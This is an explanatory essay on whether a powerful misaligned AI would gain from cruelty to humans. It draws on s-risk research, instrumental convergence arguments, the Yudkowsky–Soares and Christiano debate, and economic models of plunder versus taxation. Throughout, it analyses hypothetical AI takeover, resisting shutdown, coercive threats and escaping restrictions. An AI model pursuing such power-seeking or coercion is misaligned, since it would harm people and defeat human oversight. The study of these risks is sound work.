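# Whether a powerful AI would have reason to be cruel to humans

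## What it would mean for cruelty to pay

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly ask whether a system far more capable than people would kill them or take control away from them. A smaller literature deals with suffering, including whether such a system, or the people who direct it, would gain anything by hurting humans. This is mainly a question about incentives, because whether an AI hurts people may depend more on whether doing so helps it achieve its goals than on whether it is malicious.

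The debate grew out of work on existential risk. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), objected that this definition lumps extinction together with futures full of misery. They wanted a separate category of suffering risks, or s-risks, a term they trace to the writer Brian Tomasik. In their example, a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones would be an s-risk but hardly an existential risk.

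Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define such risks as those of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They also note that Bostrom's later chart of risks has a column for "hellish" outcomes, which are worse than death, but no concrete examples in it. Philosophers still disagree about how to weigh such outcomes against extinction. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers the two together, partly because measures against one may make the other more likely.

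Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted these risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks arise when somebody pursues a goal efficiently and causes a great deal of suffering as a side effect. Agential s-risks arise when somebody intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be the suffering of wild animals, repeated across many planets. Baumann's examples mostly concern animals and artificial minds, because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. This report covers only human victims, but it includes cruelty on less than an astronomical scale, even to a single prisoner.

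### Cruelty as a means

A cruel strategy is a course of action in which making someone suffer, or threatening to, is the means to the agent's goal. A loan shark who threatens to hurt a debtor's brother is using one, because the fear is how he gets his money. Suffering can also be incidental, as when a road crew drills at three in the morning and ruins the sleep of a whole street but gains nothing from the lost sleep. Or an agent can want suffering for its own sake, like a schoolboy who torments a classmate because he enjoys it.

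If the victims could feel neither pain nor fear, the road would still get mended, but the loan shark and the bully would gain nothing. If the debtor's rich aunt then paid the debt, the loan shark would take the money and leave the brother alone, but no payment would give the bully what he wants. Incentives almost completely explain the loan shark's cruelty. They affect how much the bully can get away with, but his taste for cruelty must have another source.

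Baumann classifies suffering differently. He counts suffering that helps somebody gain information as incidental, along with suffering that results from high economic output, such as factory farming, but he classes threats as agential. A cruel strategy can therefore be either incidental or agential. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, treats slavery as mostly incidental because slaveholders generally did not intend the suffering, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. That exception is what matters for whether cruelty is useful to those who inflict it, because whipping worked only by causing pain, while hunger and exhaustion were by-products of cheap labour.

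### What suffering might buy

Labour is the obvious area in which an AI might benefit from cruelty. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might give its worker robots or software agents the capacity for pain, if pain were the most efficient way to steer them. They are writing about minds that the AI itself designs. Human workers can already feel pain, so cruelty to them would be useful only if pain, or the fear of it, got more work out of them than pay or interest would.

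Making someone suffer, or threatening to, might also win concessions in bargaining, and the person who gives way could be someone other than the victim. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes a conflict in which a faction without compassion threatens to bring about terrible things because the other side cares. This is extortion, which means demanding something by threatening a harm that one would otherwise have no reason to inflict.

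Obedience is a more lasting arrangement, in which a ruler wants a whole population to keep following the rules. DiGiovanni mentions dictators who punish rule-breakers far too harshly for the offense, especially where the punishment also displays power. The effect on the people watching matters more than the effect on the victim. Bargaining and obedience both rest on coercion, which means getting someone to comply by making refusal worse for them, through force or the threat of it.

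The remaining use of cruelty is to get information. Sotala and Gloor take from Bostrom the case of an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. Suffering in research can be incidental or part of a cruel strategy. The pain of a drug trial is incidental, since the trial might teach just as much if the subjects felt nothing. A study of how people behave when terrified is a cruel strategy, because it can't be done without terrifying them.

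### Better than what?

A cruel strategy pays only if it yields more, after costs, than the best alternative. Write *V* for what an agent expects to get from an option, less everything the option costs it. Then cruelty pays when

$$V(\text{cruelty}) > \max\{V(\text{pay}),\, V(\text{persuade}),\, V(\text{replace}),\, V(\text{kill}),\, V(\text{ignore})\}.$$

Cruelty can be more profitable for an AI than doing nothing and still be worse than its other options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI wants ore from a mine and gets 0 if it does nothing. Forcing the miners to work with beatings produces ore worth 100 but costs 60 in guards, sabotage and escapes, for a net gain of 40. Paying the miners produces 110 and costs 50, for a net gain of 60, while using machines produces 100 and costs 20, for a net gain of 80. Someone who compared cruelty only with doing nothing would wrongly conclude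 that it pays. The ranking can also change over time, since machines may not exist yet. Sotala and Gloor note that industrialisation reduced the demand for forced labour once machines did the work better.

Anyone who predicts that a powerful AI would be cruel has to show that cruelty would be a better use of the AI's resources than the alternatives. The literature sometimes overlooks this. Althaus and Gloor write that a powerful AI without compassion would need only one action that raises its total utility and involves vast suffering, and it would take that action without reservation. That is right if the action doesn't compete with anything else the AI could do, but it usually does. The land, food, guards and energy that keep a captive workforce going could go to another project, though the competition may be weak if the AI has enough to run many projects at once.

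An agent that is indifferent to suffering would not treat the pain itself as a reason to avoid cruelty. It would consider only the consequences for its goals, such as sabotage, new enemies, and people too damaged to be useful. If anything kept it from being cruel, it would be that another option served its goals better, and that option could be killing people.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument about what an unfamiliar AI would want explains harm without mentioning cruelty. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully unless they are carefully designed. The published version (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he argues, it will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". The robot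 would do these things without hostility toward anyone. In Self-Aware Systems' later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it has a motive to rob banks because it wants money for chess books and tutors.

Bostrom (2012) generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to reach a further goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it achieves all five. Even an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on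 gathering resources to keep rechecking its count, provided it had no better option.

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. Neither gives it a direct reason to make anyone suffer. It can deal with a threat by killing, disarming or outpacing the people concerned, and a human body contains the same matter whether or not the person was in pain. To derive cruelty from the thesis, someone would have to show that hurting people works better than these other means for a wide range of goals. Bostrom does not try to show this, and writes that we can predict that the agent will pursue the convergent aims, "not the specific actions" it will take.

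Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists wiping out humans and enslaving them as two ways an AI might stop them from threatening its power. His mathematics helps explain why convergence alone doesn't determine which one an AI would choose. He describes each option by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could still bring about after taking it, and he considers an agent with randomly drawn goals. If one option keeps open every lottery that another does, plus some more, this agent is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second. This result supports the claim that agents tend to seek power.

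Many pairs of options do not nest like this. Suppose, in an example adapted from Tarsney's proof, that there are ten possible outcomes. A "shield" lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, with the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should take the shield, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that cares about a single prize should take the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of the prize instead of 1/9. We therefore can't tell which option confers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

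Killing people and keeping them under threat look like a pair of this kind. Dead people can't switch anything off, but they also can't work, hand anything over or answer questions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. The fact that something would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone that it will do so however much it harms others. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is arguing against the prediction that AI will disempower humanity, but his point also applies to cruelty. An AI that would find cruelty useful might still refrain if it gave enough weight to the people it would hurt.

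Thorstad offers little evidence that trained systems have scruples that strong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer fast, and it answered that it would not. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weak evidence about what a system would do with real power and something to gain.

### How large an advantage

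An AI has a competitive advantage when its capabilities or resources are so superior that humans cannot match it. Whether cruelty serves the AI better than the alternatives can depend on how large that advantage is.

Human labour and obedience are very valuable to an AI that still depends on people to run the power stations and make the chips, so it could gain a lot from cruelty. But the same dependence lets people retaliate, by anything from working slowly to shutting the AI down, so cruelty would probably also do the AI serious harm.

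An AI that no longer needs human workers may still face other AIs, or states, of comparable strength. Human suffering can matter to it indirectly if a rival cares about the victims. The rival can also retaliate or shelter people who escape. Bostrom concedes that strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons of agents that may have powerful competitors, in ways nobody yet fully understands.

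Bostrom calls an AI a singleton when it faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can settle global policy alone. Such an AI has little to fear from its victims, so cruelty has few downsides. Most of the gains disappear too, except perhaps information, because nobody is left worth threatening and an AI that strong can probably build better workers. It could also easily kill or ignore people instead. Total superiority therefore does not settle whether an AI would have reason to be cruel, because when the downsides are close to zero, a very small gain would be enough. Althaus and Gloor worry that an AI without concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit.

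Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and may predict rather little about agents in a crowded world where pursuing power is risky. So the argument for power-seeking is strongest for the AI that would seem to have the fewest uses for human suffering once it has won. Before then, it may have more uses for suffering, because it may still need people or have rivals to beat. Tarsney adds that an agent might accept large losses or risks to gain such power.

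### Whose goals

We have not yet specified whose goals the gains would serve. An AI may act on its own. It is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended, but this label is broad. Thorstad points out that it would apply to a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. DiGiovanni expects most possible goals to be indifferent to suffering, and an AI with such goals would have reason to be cruel only if cruelty helped achieve them.

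An AI may instead serve its operators, the people or organisations that direct it. Bostrom observes that if designers can reliably set an AI's goal, we can predict its behaviour by finding out who will build it and what they will want. Whether cruelty is worthwhile then depends on what the operators would gain or lose by it. Operators may want things that a paperclip-making AI has no use for, such as staying in office or getting even with an enemy, and a few may enjoy other people's pain. An AI that faithfully carries out its operators' aims would not protect people from such operators. DiGiovanni lists this danger among the ways progress on alignment could backfire, since the same progress would give malevolent people firmer control over a powerful technology.

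## The view that a powerful AI would have no use for human suffering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the most pessimistic people in the field, expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone on Earth. But most of their reasons for expecting death are also reasons not to expect cruelty. An AI with no feelings about people has no motive to make them suffer, and for almost any job it wants done, something else would work better than a human.

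### Indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". To hate or love people, an AI would have to give some weight to how they fare. Write its score for an outcome as

$$U = G + wH,$$

where *G* is progress on its own goal, *H* is how well humans are doing, and *w* is the weight it puts on them. If *w* is negative, the AI will give up some of its goal to make people miserable. If *w* is zero, the last term drops out and the AI will hurt someone only when doing so raises *G*.

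Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also think that "will AI hate humanity?" is the wrong question. They draw more cautious conclusions than Yudkowsky and Soares because they don't think every capable AI must seek power.

An AI that is indifferent to humans could still be dangerous to them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted to collect all of the Sun's light would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send the money without a reason.

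The comparison also gives a reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would torture people. If Arnault won't spend $77 to help a stranger, he won't spend it to torment one either, unless he gets something in return. Keeping prisoners takes food, space and guards. Anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would let Earth go dark to save a tiny fraction of its energy should also expect it not to use resources on pointless cruelty.

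### Symmetry and power plants

The AI's goal might instead have something to do with people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the hope that an AI would value humans for something we do or make, which they have met in many versions. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would love humans because we are good at simplifying things. Other people expect an AI to keep us around for our art. Elon Musk's company xAI hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value us for the truths we produce.

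Words like "truth" have pleasant associations, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about symmetry instead. Such an AI would not need to keep humans, even though they have matching left and right sides and make a lot of car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something far more symmetrical, and it could replace human industry with factories that make symmetrical objects faster.

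They say that the film *The Matrix* makes the same mistake, since its machines keep people in pods as a source of heat and electricity. There are more efficient ways to generate both. A human body can't release more energy than it took in as food, so a machine that needed heat could burn the food instead.

A powerful AI would have less to gain from cruelty because, for many tasks, a machine would outperform a human however the AI treated that person. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would have little to gain from human labour either, because he denies that comparative advantage guarantees people will be worth their upkeep.

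Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would build suffering into minds of its own design. Sotala and Gloor had suggested that it might, if pain were the most efficient way to steer its workers. In *Losing the Future*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the most efficient decision-making system would not use pain and pleasure. The chess computer Deep Blue chose moves by estimating its chances of winning, and a capacity for pain would not have helped it. They expect the future to be empty by default, with perhaps nobody around to suffer. They call their view of consciousness a guess, and it applies only to minds that the AI designs from scratch, not to people alive today, who already feel pain.

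### Soares and Christiano on why an AI would kill

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for readers who suspect that an indifferent AI would ignore humanity. He gives several reasons why it wouldn't. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it surrounds the Sun with collectors, Earth will freeze even if the AI has no interest in it. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to destroy humanity than to watch people closely enough to prevent this.

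Like Bostrom's convergent aims, these are reasons to kill people but not to torment them. Freezing to death along with the rest of the planet would be horrible, and it could cause more suffering than any torturer ever has. But this suffering would be incidental, since the AI's goal would be to collect sunlight, and it would collect just as much if everyone were unconscious.

Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares should quantify his claims. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he said humanity would happily spend more than that on all sorts of things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. With so little to gain, he argued,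 even a tiny preference about humans would affect the outcome more than the resources would. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, not 99%.

Soares considers the case where *w* in the formula above is exactly zero. Christiano argues that when killing people barely changes *G*, even a very small *w* can determine whether the AI kills them. But *w* can also be negative, and Christiano acknowledges this possibility when he says that AIs may "just not like humans very much".

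His argument is therefore a reason to think survival more likely, but not more pleasant. Yudkowsky notes that a human being runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep all of humanity going. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, which is roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A faint fondness for humans would be enough reason for an AI to use that much energy on them, but so would a faint dislike. Another commenter argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would also take few resources. The commenter meant to show that an AI could spare the resources to leave people alive, but the argument applies equally well to keeping them in a prison.

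Christiano also says a weaker AI might make threats during a takeover, and carry them out, to get humans to back down. He mentions this as a way many people could die, but threats to make people suffer could serve the same purpose. Human suffering could therefore be useful to an AI that has no feelings about people, and such an AI might adopt a cruel strategy.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He also said his post was only about AIs that are completely indifferent to us. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something similar to humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would still count as killing us.

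Whether an AI would have reason to be cruel depends a lot on how quickly it could win. An AI that needs only days would have little time to benefit from taking hostages. But if several AIs and governments struggle for years, threats could be valuable throughout, even to an AI that would have no use for people once the fighting was over. Neither man offers much evidence on this point, and Christiano's figures are his own rough guesses.

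### When people are useful

Yudkowsky and Soares concede an exception to their argument, in which the symmetry-loving AI has such a peculiar idea of symmetry that humans are the best way to satisfy it. Even then, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would clone the best specimens or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them wander. "Probably they wind up in farms", Yudkowsky and Soares write, because compact storage that uses few resources leaves room for a greater number of symmetrical humans.

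Their model is the factory farming of chickens. Hens are the most efficient source of eggs people have, and the executives who run egg farms care mainly about the number of eggs. The cheapest way to get the most eggs turned out to involve keeping hens in awful conditions, and this could happen without anyone disliking hens.

Some made-up figures show why a farmer might crowd hens even though they then lay less. Suppose a barn costs $200,000 a year to run, however many birds are in it. With 10,000 hens, there is room to walk around, and each hen lays 300 eggs a year and costs $15 to feed and replace. The barn produces 3 million eggs at about 11.7 cents each. With 20,000 hens, more of them get sick, so each lays only 270 eggs and costs $16, but the barn produces 5.4 million eggs at about 9.6 cents each. Every hen is worse off, but the farmer makes more money because the cost of the barn is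 spread over more eggs.

The farmer has some reason to look after the hens, because dead hens don't lay eggs. He will pay for feed and medicine as long as they bring in more than they cost. But this gives him no reason to provide comfort that costs more than the extra eggs are worth.

Breeding can build suffering into an animal's body. Farmers bred hens that lay faster than the hens of a thousand years ago. They also bred meat chickens to grow as much flesh as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some modern birds have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Even farmers who know their cattle individually decide which animals may mate, since the wrong pairing would cost them money. An AI that farmed humans could go further and redesign them. It might remove their capacity for pain if pain reduced the yield, but if pain made no difference, it would have no reason to remove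 it.

Almost all of this suffering is incidental. If the hens felt nothing, the farmer would crowd them just as tightly, and the broilers would grow just as fast. An electric fence around cattle, however, works only because the shock hurts, and a farmer whose cattle felt no pain would have to build something stronger. The prod that drives an animal onto a truck also works only because it hurts. These are cruel strategies, though the fence is a mild one, since most cattle soon learn to keep away from it.

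Hens lay eggs and broilers gain weight without cooperating, so a farmer has a use for pain only when an animal must do something, such as walk up a ramp. If an AI wanted human bodies for their symmetry, locked doors and feeding tubes would be enough. If it wanted people to work, reveal a password or sign a document, it would need their cooperation, and fear is one way to get it. Farming is therefore a good model of how an AI could treat people terribly without caring whether they suffered. It is a weaker model of forced labour or interrogation, where an AI could use pain to get cooperation but could also use payment or persuasion.

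Some farms have improved because people who care about chickens put pressure on them. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this concern has to come from somebody with power, since wanting cheap eggs will never produce it. People farmed by an AI with no rivals would have no powerful outsiders to speak for them, so any such concern would have to come from the AI itself.

An AI that farmed people only because it lacked a better technology would stop when it found one, and it might then have no reason to keep them alive. Similarly, start-ups are trying to make meat without animals, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows. Soares makes the same point about horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the invention of the car. The farming could last much longer if the AI's goal required actual human beings, because no invention could replace them.

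### Death as the usual outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction much more likely than any future in which people survive and suffer. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, they write that they expect superintelligence to just kill us, "but only mostly". An AI might keep records of humanity, and in some exotic scenarios it occasionally runs emulations of people (working copies of their minds) in a controlled setting. They call most of these endings unhappy, and think the result would probably be horrible if an AI found humans the most fascinating thing possible. They attach no number to "mostly", so their estimate of the chance of such an ending could be one in ten or one in a million.

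Other forecasts in this debate are mostly about death. A commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and later lowered this to about 20%. Readers can infer very little about cruelty from such an estimate, because it doesn't cover how the AI would treat the survivors.

An AI that cared about us slightly might pose a greater risk of suffering than one that didn't care at all. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up a small preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant people's vengeful wishes along with their kind ones, and so fill the world with pain. Or it might alter people to suit its other preferences, much as human conservationists might like to edit parasites out of nature. They offer these as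 examples, not predictions. The suffering would come from a distorted kind of concern, not from the AI using pain as a tool.

### How many goals involve people?

The prediction that a powerful AI would kill humans rather than make them suffer depends partly on a claim about the range of goals an AI could have. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the public debate about AI risk, traces an argument that AI will cause human extinction, which 12 speakers made in 14 places. One step in the argument is that most possible goals have no place for humans. If an AI has such a goal, it will kill us, and it would have reason to torture us only as a means to something else.

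*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a slightly different claim, that most of the goals an AI could have would be bad for people because people need very specific conditions to flourish. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that death is more likely than suffering. The paper's example is superintelligent aliens with the power to "enslave or annihilate humanity", either of which would be bad for us.

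*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out the strong version step by step. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect. An AI with an imperfect goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Disruption on a large enough scale will kill people, who depend on those surroundings. A sufficiently powerful AI can get around any restrictions meant to stop it. The researchers take no position on whether the conclusion is true, and they suspect that current science may be unable to test it. For example, a useful model would have to allow for an AI dismantling nearly everything and still be simple enough for experts to solve.

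No step in this argument requires anyone to suffer. But Kovarik and colleagues think one way an AI could escape its restrictions is by acting through people, whom it could micromanage. People would be useful to it until it escaped, and it might find frightened people easier to manage. Extinction follows from the argument only in the limit of extreme optimisation, so the argument doesn't rule out cruelty before then.

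A larger problem is that nobody picks an AI's goal at random from all possible goals. Developers train AI systems on human writing, give them tasks that people want done, and reward them for answers that people like. When this training goes wrong, the resulting goal may be a distorted version of something human, such as getting approval or keeping a conversation going. There is also no obvious way to count goals, and the share that involves people depends on the method used. Most descriptions of a possible universe don't mention people, but most instructions given to a chatbot concern them in some way.

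Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers. First, they doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from whatever its training data mentions, and they suspect that this habit is a human quirk. Second, they argue that an AI that wanted the kind of truths humans express could get more of them by means other than keeping humans. Likewise, an AI that wanted enjoyable conversations might build artificial partners that were more agreeable than humans and needed fewer resources.

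It helps to multiply the steps out. For people to suffer because of what an AI ultimately wants, its goal must involve humans, it must keep real humans instead of substitutes, and it must treat them badly:

$$P(\text{suffering}) = P(\text{involves humans}) \times P(\text{keeps them} \mid \text{involves}) \times P(\text{treats them badly} \mid \text{keeps}).$$

Someone who pictures a goal drawn at random might put the first factor at one in a billion, which makes the other two almost irrelevant. A person who gives more weight to how much of an AI's training concerns people might put it at one in two. With that second estimate, if the other factors were one in twenty and one in two, the result would be a little over 1%. These numbers are all invented, but they show that the reply about training seriously weakens the argument from counting goals, and that the case for extinction must then rely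 mainly on the claim that an AI would prefer substitutes.

That claim is persuasive when the AI's goal describes a kind of thing, such as pleasant conversation, because something other than humans may fit the description better. It is much less persuasive when the goal refers to particular people. An AI that wanted its actual users to approve of it could not satisfy that goal with imitations, so it would have a reason to keep those users alive but little reason to care whether they meant what they said. If it counted a frightened person's praise as approval, threatening them might be the easiest way to get it.

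## The view that self-interest would restrain a powerful AI

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to get rid of people because it could make better use of the world without them. Some economists and lawyers assume an equally selfish AI but are more hopeful. They argue that if people produce things the AI wants, it loses by ruining them, just as a government loses revenue if it taxes its farmers into starvation.

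The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in 1993. A bandit who roams between villages takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps his rivals out does better by taking a regular share and leaving the villagers enough to plant again. This stationary bandit has an encompassing interest, a stake in the productivity of the people he expects to keep taking from.

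Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's idea and two related ones to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips, so it needs zinc, and humans own the zinc. Thompson begins with a world in which people can punish the AI, then removes their protections one at a time. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor get away from it, and the AI cares little about the future.

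### Punishment and escape

In the first model, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing leaves the AI better off than buying if people do nothing, but worse off if they respond with fines, cuts to its electricity or the loss of its internet access. So its choice depends on whether people would really respond. If a theft does 10 units of damage, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs 4 units, they will do it. If it costs 15, they will put up with the theft, and an AI that knows this will steal.

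Thompson says that the same reasoning applies to an AI that gets what it wants through force, fraud or blackmail, so it applies to cruel strategies too. The reasoning offers less protection against cruelty to a few people, because he treats humanity as a single player that compares its total losses from the AI's actions with its total losses from punishing the AI. He accepts that humanity would tolerate some harm, just as societies tolerate some crime. For example, people might not help a prisoner whom the AI mistreats if shutting the AI down would black out a city.

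In the second model, the AI is too strong to punish but has neighbours of equal strength. People now have an outside option, an alternative to dealing with the AI, because they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI takes all their zinc, they leave for good, but if it takes only some, they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

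People flee cruelty as well as taxes, so the chance to leave should discourage both. But the model assumes that the rival AI will take less than the one people are fleeing, and that the first AI can't stop them from going. Thompson acknowledges that AIs might collude. The chance to leave would also give an AI a reason to be cruel, because it could keep its miners from fleeing to a neighbour by guarding the border and making an example of anyone it caught crossing.

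### Taxing instead of taking everything

Now suppose there is only one such AI, and nobody can leave. It can take everything people have at once and get *S*, but they will then produce less, so in every later year it can take only a smaller amount, *s*. Or it can tax them, taking *T* each year and leaving them enough to make further production worthwhile.

The choice depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. If *δ* is 0.9, a tonne of zinc next year is worth 90% as much to the AI as a tonne today, and a tonne the year after is worth 81% as much. Taxing forever is then worth

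$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta},$$

while taking everything now, and whatever there is to take afterwards, is worth

$$S + \delta s + \delta^2 s + \dots = S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Taxing is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δ*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T.$$

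The left-hand side is the fall in the AI's takings after a year of plunder, discounted because it comes later. The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of plundering.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The condition becomes 8*δ* ≥ 4, so the AI will tax if *δ* is at least 0.5. At 0.5, both options are worth 12. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 28. An AI wouldn't have to be especially patient to prefer taxing. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan.

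Even an AI that expects to live a long time will give less weight to the future if it might not be in charge by then. Suppose it values next year's zinc at 95% of this year's, but has only an even chance of still being in control to collect it. Its effective *δ* is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so it takes everything. Self-interest therefore offers the least protection during a struggle for power, which is also when Christiano thought an AI might make threats.

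Some safety researchers have suggested giving AIs only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses the same formula to warn that such an AI would have more reason to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

A patient AI might go further and make a commitment, binding itself in advance to act in a certain way even if that later works against its interests. It could fix its tax rate or promise a hearing before it seizes anything, as some human rulers have done to encourage investment. People who trusted the promise would build more mines, and the AI would collect part of the extra zinc. Random cruelty would have the opposite effect, since a miner who may be hurt however hard he works has little reason to work hard. However, this reasoning does not count against hurting only the miners who miss their quota.

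### Paying in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people. This could happen if many AIs had insecure claims to the same zinc, so that none expected to be back next year. Each would then be like the roaming bandit, with no reason to tax people.

He takes the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa in the late precolonial period. People can protect themselves by owning nothing worth stealing. They dig only as much zinc as they need, and an AI that wants more has to pay first and wait for delivery. If a delivery is worth *E* to the AI after it has paid, and the wait reduces this to *βE*, the AI will pay if *βE* is at least what it could get by ignoring people and doing something else. With *E* at 5 and the alternative worth 3, it will pay if *β* is at least 0.6. If *β* is lower, the AI leaves people alone and they stay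 poor.

This is a clever argument against theft, but it would be much weaker against forced labour. In the model, the AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't order the miners to dig and punish those who refuse. Thompson is right that nobody can steal zinc that hasn't been mined yet, but coercion is a way to get people to mine it. Fear plays a small role even in the version where everyone trades. One reason the miners keep their side of the bargain is that the AI would seize what little they had if they took the payment and dug nothing.

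### Bees and their replacements

People who find the apocalyptic view too gloomy sometimes compare humans facing a powerful AI to bees facing humans. Bees pollinate crops, so people who understand this have a selfish reason to protect them, even though a far-sighted bee in 10,000 BC might have expected people to wipe out its species once they became powerful enough. This comparison is more useful here than examples of trade between countries because it doesn't require the two sides to be close to equal in strength.

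Even if self-interest led a powerful AI to keep people alive because they were useful, we could infer little from that about how they would live. People find hens useful and still keep many of them in poor conditions. The stronger party can also take away the weaker one's option to leave, as some beekeepers do when they clip a queen's wings to stop a swarm from leaving with her. And a beekeeper who thinks only of money will leave a colony enough honey for the winter as long as that is cheaper than buying new bees in the spring.

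Thompson's model gives the AI no equivalent of buying new bees, but it is easy to add one. The following extension is not his. Suppose the AI can take everything, spend *K* on clearing people away, and fill the space with machines that yield *R* every year from then on. This is worth

$$S - K + \frac{\delta R}{1-\delta}.$$

If *K* is 12, *R* is 8 and the earlier numbers stay the same, clearing people away is expensive, but the machines yield 2 more each year than the tax did.

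| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Take everything | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 28.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |

An impatient AI plunders, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces people. With these numbers, the AI switches from taxing people to replacing them at a *δ* of 0.8. It bears the loss from clearing people away once but gets the extra yield every year, so a patient enough AI will replace people whenever *R* is larger than *T*. If the machines yielded only 5 a year, even the most patient AI would go on taxing.

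Patience therefore protects people only if their output stays worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them. Thompson assumes it would, because he thinks the AI has better uses for its computing power than digging zinc. If he is wrong, a far-sighted AI is more dangerous than a moderately greedy one, though its treatment of people is closer to what Soares predicts than to cruelty.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer such an AI, unless they could do something for it with fewer resources than it would need to do the same thing itself.

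### Trade, contracts and the cost of war

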